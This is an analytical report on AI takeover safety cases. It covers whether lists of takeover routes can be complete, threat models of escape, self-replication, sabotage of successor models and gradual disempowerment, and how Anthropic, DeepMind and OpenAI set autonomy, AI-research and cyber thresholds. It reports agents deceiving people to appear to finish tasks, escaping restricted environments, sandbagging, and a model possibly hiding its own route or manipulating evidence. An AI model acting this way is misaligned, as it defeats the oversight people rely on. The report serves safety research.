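DeepMind's reviewers described a small version of this inside one company. A team first uses AI for code review and documentation, then gives it more freedom as it proves reliable, and eventually lets it write most of the software. By then, the staff may no longer understand their systems well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The reviewers considered the ability to act autonomously the only strictly necessary capability. They noted that such drift happens even in industries with decades of experience managing danger.

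An inability argument can't do much about gradual disempowerment. The route requires AI that is good and cheap enough to do people's jobs, which is what developers are trying to build. A low stealth score is irrelevant because the route doesn't require hiding anything. If one developer held its model back, customers could use another, so a safety case for one model is probably the wrong place to deal with the problem.

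The process might not run to completion, because it would take years, people would see much of it happening, and they could use obedient AI systems to help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people would have to act through governments and markets, which would be losing their reasons to respond to them. Neither side has much direct evidence, since no society has yet automated most of its work.

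A developer could reasonably leave gradual disempowerment out of a safety case about takeover, because in that scenario no AI system is trying to take power. But the developer should say that the safety case excludes it. Otherwise, a reader told that a model cannot complete any route to takeover may conclude that people will stay in control.

### What nuclear engineers concluded

Nuclear engineers have also faced the completeness problem. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of severe accidents. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches according to which safety systems work. Critics asked how the analysts could know that they had included every important sequence, and the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

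The Lewis report appeared in September 1978. The group thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also said that no fault tree or event tree can be mathematically complete. Analysts can instead aim for reasonable assurance that whatever they have left out adds only a little to the risk, which in the invented example means defending the 3%.

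Six months later, the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply that would have protected the core. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks as an important source of risk. But it mostly considered how operators might fail to do something necessary, and it missed that they could complete this route to a meltdown by turning down a safety system that was working.

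The Lewis group also wanted the industry to learn more from its operating experience, and in 1979 the commission began to review reactor incidents systematically for signs of how a worse accident could happen. A record of incidents can expose gaps because it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. METR did something similar for AI when it collected incidents for its Frontier Risk Report from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how deceptive the agent had been.

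METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Yet most of the lists were written with a model that pursues a hidden goal in mind. Until April 2026, Anthropic's list left out harm that a model causes as a side effect of finishing a task. By September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) had counted three major incidents in which agents got out of the restricted environments meant to contain them.

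However, incidents are a less reliable guide for AI than for reactors. A reactor works in much the same way for decades, so old incidents remain relevant, but incidents with last year's AI models reveal only the routes those models could start on.

### Searching a system part by part

Engineers also have methods for searching more systematically. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team goes through a plant's design one section at a time, applying a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to quantities such as flow and pressure. The team has to ask what would cause reverse flow in a particular pipe and what would happen next, even if reverse flow seems absurd there.

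Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which applies a similar discipline to control. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it when the system is in the wrong state, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, they work out how each of these failures could happen.

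Shutting down an AI agent is one such control action. For the third question, analysts consider a shutdown that comes too late, and then why it might be late. DeepMind's reviewers found several reasons, including unclear authority, competing incentives and doubt about whether an anomaly is a real incident. None of these is a capability of the model, so someone who starts from a list of capabilities could easily miss them.

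The reviewers criticised DeepMind for not giving them a model of the system, and cited Leveson's method as an example of what they wanted. They built their own, with eleven components in four layers. It includes the staff who assign and review work, the software that gives an agent its tools and memory, the safety monitors, and the language model itself. DeepMind's paper described three kinds of sabotage, but the reviewers found no argument that this list was complete and no sign that DeepMind had found them with a recognised method.

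These methods would probably find many missing ways to complete a route, because the team has to examine every part of the system. They work less well for combinations of components, because even eleven components form 55 pairs. They also can't find a danger that comes from outside the diagram. For example, an analyst who diagrams a single company will not find gradual disempowerment, in which every part of that company may be working as intended. Unlike a pipe in an industrial plant, a misaligned model might also look for parts of the system that the analysts left out of the diagram.

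In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University instead propose that confidence in a claim should grow as its supporters rule out specific reasons it might be false. They record the result as a pair of numbers, so 8|10 means the team has raised ten doubts and eliminated eight.

The second number includes only the doubts that somebody has raised. A careless team that thinks of eight doubts and eliminates them all will report 8|8. A more thorough team might understand the same system better and report 8|12. The record is useful for tracking unfinished work, but it is poor evidence that the list of doubts is complete. Assurance 2.0, the method that DeepMind's reviewers used, has the same limitation, because somebody has to think of each doubt first.

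The reviewers' experience suggests that a structured method can even lose ideas. At the end of the review, they reread their first notes and found a few significant points that the team had never developed. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly able to do it.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, in effect putting the AI system on trial. This addresses incentives more than method, because a developer has commercial reasons to stop looking for missing routes, while whoever wrote the risk case would be trying to find one.

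### Estimating how many routes nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same program.

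Suppose two teams separately list routes to takeover. Team A finds nine and Team B finds seven, and five routes are on both lists. These numbers are invented too. Team A found five of Team B's seven routes, or about 71%. If it also found about 71% of all the routes there are, the total is

N ≈ (9 × 7) / 5 = 12.6

Together, the teams have found 9 + 7 − 5 = 11 different routes, so the estimate suggests that one or two are still missing.

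With such small numbers, the estimate depends heavily on how the teams match their lists. If they decide that one of the five shared routes is two different ones, the overlap falls to four. The estimated total rises to 15.75, against 12 found, so nearly four would be missing. If they find a sixth match, the estimated total falls to 10.5, against ten found, and the lists look almost complete. Teams could easily disagree about how to match real lists. For example, Balesni and colleagues put escape and the disabling of controls in the same scenario, while Anthropic has separate routes for a copy that escapes and a copy that stays inside the company.

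The more serious problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently and that every route is about equally easy to find. Suppose there are 30 routes. Thirteen are the kind that people with a background in AI safety think of, and the other 17 depend on details of banking, law or military supply that neither team knows. One team could still find nine routes and the other seven, with five in common, and they would still estimate a total of 12.6. That is close to the 13 they were capable of finding, and the estimate would be the same if there were 170 routes they could not find instead of 17.

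The field is small, so its researchers are likely to share blind spots. Joshua Clymer helped write both the general guide to safety cases and Balesni and colleagues' paper on scheming. David Lindner worked on the scheming paper and on DeepMind's safety case. David Krueger helped write the general guide and *Gradual Disempowerment*. DeepMind's reviewers had read METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. When these groups list the same route, it may be because the route is obvious or because they have read each other's work.

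Developers could reduce the problem by recruiting teams with different backgrounds, such as bankers, military planners and criminal investigators, and keeping them apart until they have finished. But if each team keeps to its own specialty, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. If two teams found nine and seven routes, with one in common, the estimate would be 63 routes in total.

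Even with a good estimate of the number of missing routes, the developer would still need to know how likely each one is to be open. If 1.6 routes are missing and each has a 1% chance of being open, they add 1.6 percentage points to the bound. But the 1% figure came from tests designed for the listed routes, so it may not apply to missing ones. If each missing route has a 10% chance of being open, they add 16 percentage points, more than the entire 12% bound in the earlier example. Capture–recapture is therefore more useful for showing that a list is incomplete than for showing that it is complete. A small overlap between two teams with similar backgrounds is a strong sign that many routes are missing, but a large overlap may only mean that the teams think alike.

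### When an incomplete list is good enough

Developers can reply that they don't need a complete list. Whether they are right depends on how capable the model is.

A safety case for a very weak model doesn't need a list of routes. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, struggled to write a coherent page, so it will fail on every route that requires it to do anything difficult, including routes nobody has imagined. This argument depends on a wide margin of safety, and it stops working at about the point where agents can work on their own for days and get hold of resources that nobody gave them.

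The leading models had reached that point by early 2026. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, and that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The risk can still be low after this point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For models like these, a developer has to give a more specific reason than the models' general weakness.

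The more specific reason is that unlisted routes probably require many of the same abilities as listed ones. Anthropic has relied on this since its pilot report. Almost any long plan to take power requires good judgement, reliability and some ability to avoid notice, so evidence that a model lacks one of these also counts against unlisted plans. This is a modest version of DeepMind's shortcut. DeepMind said that all routes share a prerequisite, but this argument needs only most of them to share one, so a single counter-example doesn't refute it.

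This reply can hold long after the argument from general weakness has failed, because the model needs to lack only one of the shared abilities. METR found that agents in early 2026 were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering. The reply fails for long routes once a model can carry out a complex plan over weeks without being noticed. By April 2026, Anthropic was relying only on limits on how covertly and reliably Mythos Preview could act, which left it little margin. The reply was never strong for a harmful act that takes one simple step, and it doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment at any level of capability.

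Developers can also point out that a safety case only has to show that the risk is small. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case this way and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The Lewis group took a similar view of reactors. But a developer who allows a 3% risk from unlisted routes is already at 30 times a 0.1% limit before counting the listed ones. Meeting such a limit would take very strong evidence that the unlisted routes are closed, and a capable team's failure to find more routes after searching hard is only moderate evidence.

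That evidence loses its value when the model becomes better than the red team at finding routes. Until then, if experts cannot think of a route, the model probably can't either. Clymer and colleagues note that a red team testing a developer's defences has some advantages: it knows about precautions the developer has kept secret, can try again after a failure, and can use AI to help. But they doubt that developers could still show that the red team is good enough once models produce work beyond human ability. A model might not be able to put enough computing power into planning to use its advantage, though they are unsure how far that argument goes. The model will probably overtake the red team at different times in different fields, so the red team might still match it in politics after falling behind in computer security.

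One obvious check is to have the model itself search for missing routes. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model's search may become the best one available if the model is trustworthy, but an untrustworthy model has a reason to leave out the route it would use.

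## How do developers set thresholds, and where is the one for autonomy?

Developers use capability thresholds to mark the point at which a model becomes worrying, which even a complete list of routes doesn't specify. They publish these thresholds in documents known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have one, and each derives its thresholds from routes in a different way.

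### From a route to a threshold

Google DeepMind analyses the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to follow one. This set is a capability bundle. Requiring it to be minimal excludes capabilities that are merely useful. However, an analysis of the main foreseeable paths may miss a route that nobody foresaw. DeepMind keeps looking for further areas of risk, but it accepts the risk from a model that has reached none of the thresholds defined so far. It publishes those thresholds without the paths behind them, so an outsider can't check whether a set is minimal.

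OpenAI starts from capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability behind it closely:

1. Someone can trace a plausible chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely follows the potential for harm.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
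4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

The three capabilities that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which the model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it creates an unprecedented danger.

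The condition about measurement matters most for takeover. If a capability could plausibly lead to disaster but nobody has a good test for it, OpenAI puts it in a "research category" and studies it without setting levels. This is understandable, since a threshold nobody can measure would never trigger anything, but a capability without a threshold may still be dangerous.

Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of safeguards to each threshold. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has instead paired thresholds with a "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make about the risk. The company says it can't tell far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and thinks that outside bodies should eventually judge. It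 presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if its competitors don't.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that serious sabotage is plausible. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument for safety can at first be fairly simple and rest heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will need some combination of restrictions, monitoring, tests of the model's capacity for sabotage, and evidence about how it tends to behave.

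Anthropic therefore has to write down the inability argument once a model crosses this threshold. DeepMind and OpenAI mostly rely on a model's inability below a threshold and on safeguards above it. In April 2025, OpenAI said that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Developers test at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. That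 makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a way to dismiss a warning.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends whether to treat the real threshold as crossed or to investigate further. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

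How wide the margin has to be depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. A common yardstick is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g<sup>t</sup> over t years without a test. A margin of M is wide enough only if

g<sup>t</sup> < M

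Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold margin. Its current policy illustrates ordinary progress with an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. A developer who tested every six months would then see threefold growth between tests, well within the margin. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. A model could then be below the alert threshold at one test and past the real threshold by the next. To keep growth between tests within the margin, the developer would have to test more often than every five months.

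A threshold for automated AI research is therefore partly about how long the other tests stay valid. Google DeepMind allows for this by saying it may test more often or move its alerts if progress makes the margin too small.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that, in the policy's first year, its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, with informal estimates of how much capability later improvements would add.

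### Combinations of domains

Most thresholds cover one domain at a time, but there are a few exceptions in the frameworks. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass the company's technical safeguards and so compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. DeepMind's newer level for stealth and situational awareness requires two abilities together. Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to a full bundle, because it covers autonomy, subterfuge, and the access people have given the model.

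A model that is moderately good at hacking, earning money and working alone could stay below all of OpenAI's High thresholds, even if those abilities together were enough to complete a route to takeover.

### How autonomy became AI research

The early thresholds for autonomy concerned a model's ability to survive. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". OpenAI defines this as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep going, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. These abilities are close to what a model would need for the escape route.

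Anthropic later said it set its replication threshold so that it would have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", so a model that reached it would get more testing but would not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. It had decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not justify the next tier of protection.

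Anthropic's autonomy tests at the time used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Models have since far exceeded that level.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, reasoning that a model able to speed up AI development could bring unpredictable advances faster than anyone could assess the dangers. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level when it could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy has no separate level for entry-level work.

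OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and replication. Of the three, it tracks only self-improvement. It classed the other two as research categories because its threat models for them were not yet mature enough.

A good argument for the change is that a model too weak at hacking or persuasion to take over may still be able to help build a successor with the missing skill, if it can do AI research. Google DeepMind calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" for a similar reason, since it can lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or wider social disruption. One threshold can therefore give warning of many dangers. But a model might be able to follow a route to takeover that requires no research long before it reaches the research threshold.

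### The current thresholds side by side

Each of the three companies describes automated research both by whether AI could replace researchers and by how much it speeds up progress.

| Framework | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as an industry-wide recommendation |
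| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | People have used a model to accelerate AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | A safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical level | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

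OpenAI also has a High level, which a model reaches when it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At this level, OpenAI requires stronger security but none of the safeguards against misalignment that it requires at the High level for cyber.

OpenAI's levels are the oldest, and the company has said it will change its approach. In August 2026, after an incident involving one of its agents and signs that a coming model might reach the Critical cyber level, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise its Preparedness Framework. In September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety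 cases a goal to build towards and said it was still working on the rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework defines the company's own approach.

### What counts as faster progress

OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for the speed of progress, and DeepMind gives no number. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling, measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

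Anthropic defines a doubled pace as one year bringing as much progress as two years did before, so ninefold growth becomes 81-fold rather than eighteenfold. The company stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress does not rise in proportion to effort. An earlier version of the policy left this unclear, and Anthropic changed the wording in April 2026 after readers pointed out the problem.

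Anthropic changed the threshold again in July to exclude cases where AI models doing research only offset a slowdown. If the easy improvements ran out, progress might fall to half its old pace without the models' help. Models that made up the difference would double the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count because there would be no particular reason to expect progress to speed up. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

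The July decision is defensible for forecasting runaway progress but less suitable for an inability argument about takeover. In the example, the models are doing half the work of AI research, so they would have plenty of opportunity to sabotage a successor and probably enough knowledge to do it, even though the threshold would not have moved.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level has a related weakness. A model reaches it when people *have used* the model to speed up development. Taken literally, this means a new model that nobody has used can't have reached the level, whatever it can do. OpenAI deals with this more clearly. It calls its superhuman researcher a leading indicator, which a developer can look for before feeling the effects of any speed-up, and calls the measured speed-up a lagging indicator.

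### Routes that need no research ability

A model can attempt several routes to takeover, such as escaping or steering officials' decisions, without being able to replace a research department. Even sabotaging a successor's training takes less ability than doing all of the work, because the model only has to understand it well enough to spoil it.

Anthropic covers these routes best, because its misalignment threshold requires only a "moderate" capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, and its risk reports still include the escape route. Google DeepMind has no replication threshold, so its main defences against a model that could survive alone are its stealth and situational awareness level and the security measures it uses to stop anyone, including the model, from taking the weights. OpenAI says it may start tracking replication if a model becomes capable of it. Its definition excludes replication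 that uses a capability it already tracks, such as hacking, presumably because the cyber threshold is meant to cover that.

Developers also have less reason to test for something when no threshold depends on the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, not a developer, published the best-known public test, RepliBench, in 2025. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

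Scores like these once supported an inability argument. But the institute tested models from early 2025, and a model from late 2026 might complete the steps they failed. METR found in early 2026 that agents inside the big developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not sustain a large one. That finding is a better guide to how much of this route models still can't complete, though it partly reflects the developers' ability to find and shut down such a deployment as well as the models' own limits.

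### How Anthropic ruled out its threshold for Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, was still in force. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult". The main evidence for its determination was the survey that asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

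Later that month, Anthropic argued in its first company-wide Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, but did not agree that Anthropic had shown it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

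Some of the criticism was about the survey, which METR again found too small. METR added that the questions were too coarse and that their framing could affect the answers. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and one answer is about 6% of a sample of 16 people.

The more important objection was that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace anyone. Suppose that AI takes over a share *a* of researchers' work and does it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

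1 / (1 − a)

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 80%, five times as fast. In both cases every researcher is still needed, so all 16 staff could truthfully answer that the model can't replace even the most junior of them. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments also need computing power and time to run, and faster research does not bring equally faster progress. Still, the staff were asked about replacement, and a "no" is weak evidence about how much the model speeds up research.

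Anthropic's current threshold partly addresses this objection, because a doubling of progress would cross it even if the models can't replace the staff. The February argument did not properly cover this possibility.

METR accepted the "very low" rating because, since the release, its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer them a wider range of answers and publish other evidence that would give earlier warning.

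### Just below two

By August 2026 the argument had moved past whether AI could replace a junior researcher. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's second Risk Report said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company's staff added to production systems, and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog's commentary, described the company as noticeably less sure of this than before.

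The private report put the acceleration closer to the threshold than the public version suggested. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

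Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR later studied this pace with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

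The range is so wide that Anthropic could be well short of a doubling or well past it. An inability argument needs evidence that a model is below the threshold, which this range can't provide. The whole range is below OpenAI's fivefold figure, although OpenAI uses a different baseline. A speedup that crosses one company's threshold may therefore not cross another's.

Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

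This problem will probably get worse, because the best evidence about automated research now comes from inside the companies. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Google DeepMind already says that it may use its own rate of progress to judge whether a model has reached its research levels. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than it does to get AI research out of its models, so it is less likely to underestimate their ability at research than at, say, cyberattacks.

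Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers make some of this evidence public by reporting how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams have.

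### Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold

On 9 November 2026, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for AI research, but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned share offering that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

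As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic expects can meet the threshold, as can one it has observed. Including forecasts gives people time to prepare, which is the purpose of a threshold, but it also means Anthropic has declared the threshold met without identifying a model that meets it.

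Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and several of its commitments depend on that label. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment to delay does not apply if competitors are close behind and have not made strong arguments of their own.

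The policy also says that the argument for safety should change at this point, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be good at deception. Anthropic says developers should consider carefully whether AI has manipulated the key evidence, which would include any evidence that a model is incapable of taking over.

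## How are cyber thresholds set?

Hacking is easier to score than AI research because a model either gets into a system or it doesn't. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose cyber for the full inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, the paper behind AISI's template, partly because security experts know a good deal about how people carry out cyberattacks. The paper shows how much a developer has to establish to get from a test score to the claim that a model is safe to release.

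### One claim, from the top down

The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably judge an AI model against a numerical risk limit, and that a number would give an impression of more rigour than the tests can provide.

The developer then lists threat models, each a combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues work through one in full, in which the attacker, a technical non-expert, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid.

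| Step | Claim | What has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose one |
| Threat model | The model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker | Low scores on two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them |
| Proxy tasks | Failing these tasks means that this threat model is of no concern | Experiments or expert judgement linking the tasks and pass levels to real attacks |
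| Evaluation settings | The tests cover the ways an attacker might really use the model | Expert advice on which settings matter |
| Result | The score was no higher than an apprentice's | Test records and an independent review |
| Elicitation | The low score reflects a lack of ability | A documented search for the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning, plus checks for sandbagging |

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. A tester hides a string of characters in a computer system, and whoever retrieves it solves the task. This makes scoring simple, but a score means little until the developer knows how well real non-experts and apprentices do without the model.

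Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts with only a search engine solve 3 out of 20 tasks, and apprentices solve 8. If non-experts who also have the model solve 6, the model has doubled their score, but the claim still holds because they score below the apprentices. The threshold therefore allows a fair amount of help. It also doesn't cover the number of attacks, so a model would pass even if it let each attacker go after a hundred targets at once, as long as it didn't improve their skill. Goemans and colleagues say later work should address this.

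The result of a cyber test can depend on how the model is used. In some tests, people chat with the model while they work on the task. In others, the model works as an agent with its own tools, either alone or with hints from a person. A developer who runs only chat tests could miss a danger, because an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model.

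Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to most of these steps. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model is bad at. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers. A government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software weaknesses that the evaluators have never seen. The paper recommends a conservative threshold for elicitation problems like this last one. At the bottom of the argument, Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be misleadingly low.

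### Attacks that are not on the list

The template's focus on the easiest attacks is reasonable for a weak model, but it assumes that attacks fall on a single scale of difficulty. A model might be useless to a novice who doesn't know what to ask and still save an expert weeks of work.

Goemans and colleagues say their threat models are only illustrations and are not meant to be exhaustive. In their conclusion, they ask whether anyone can tell that a list includes every relevant threat model, and describe this uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. A difficulty specific to cyber is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need their help to compile the list.

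To cover attacks that nobody has foreseen, the template divides all attacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which don't. This division is complete by definition. Since nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

This argument relies on people noticing harm and stopping it, so it is no longer an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could happen faster than people can respond, that monitoring may not catch misuse in time if a model's weights are public, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. They also left out attacks that an AI system carries out by itself, an ability they considered speculative in 2024.

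### The thresholds in force

Two of the three big developers have a cyber threshold in their frameworks. OpenAI's definition uses the term "zero-day", which means a weakness that the software's makers don't yet know about. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a weakness.

| Developer and level | A model reaches the level when | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It removes a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Tighter security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
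| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, it can develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a broad goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before outside release, and somewhat tighter security |
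| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its policy's table | Not applicable |

Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. It classes cyber as a misuse risk, so a model that reaches the cyber level needs extra deployment safeguards before outside release but not for internal use. If such a model were misaligned and DeepMind's staff were using it, the company would have to rely on its separate level for stealth and situational awareness to catch the problem. DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection for the model's weights, partly because it expects automated defences to help if somebody steals them.

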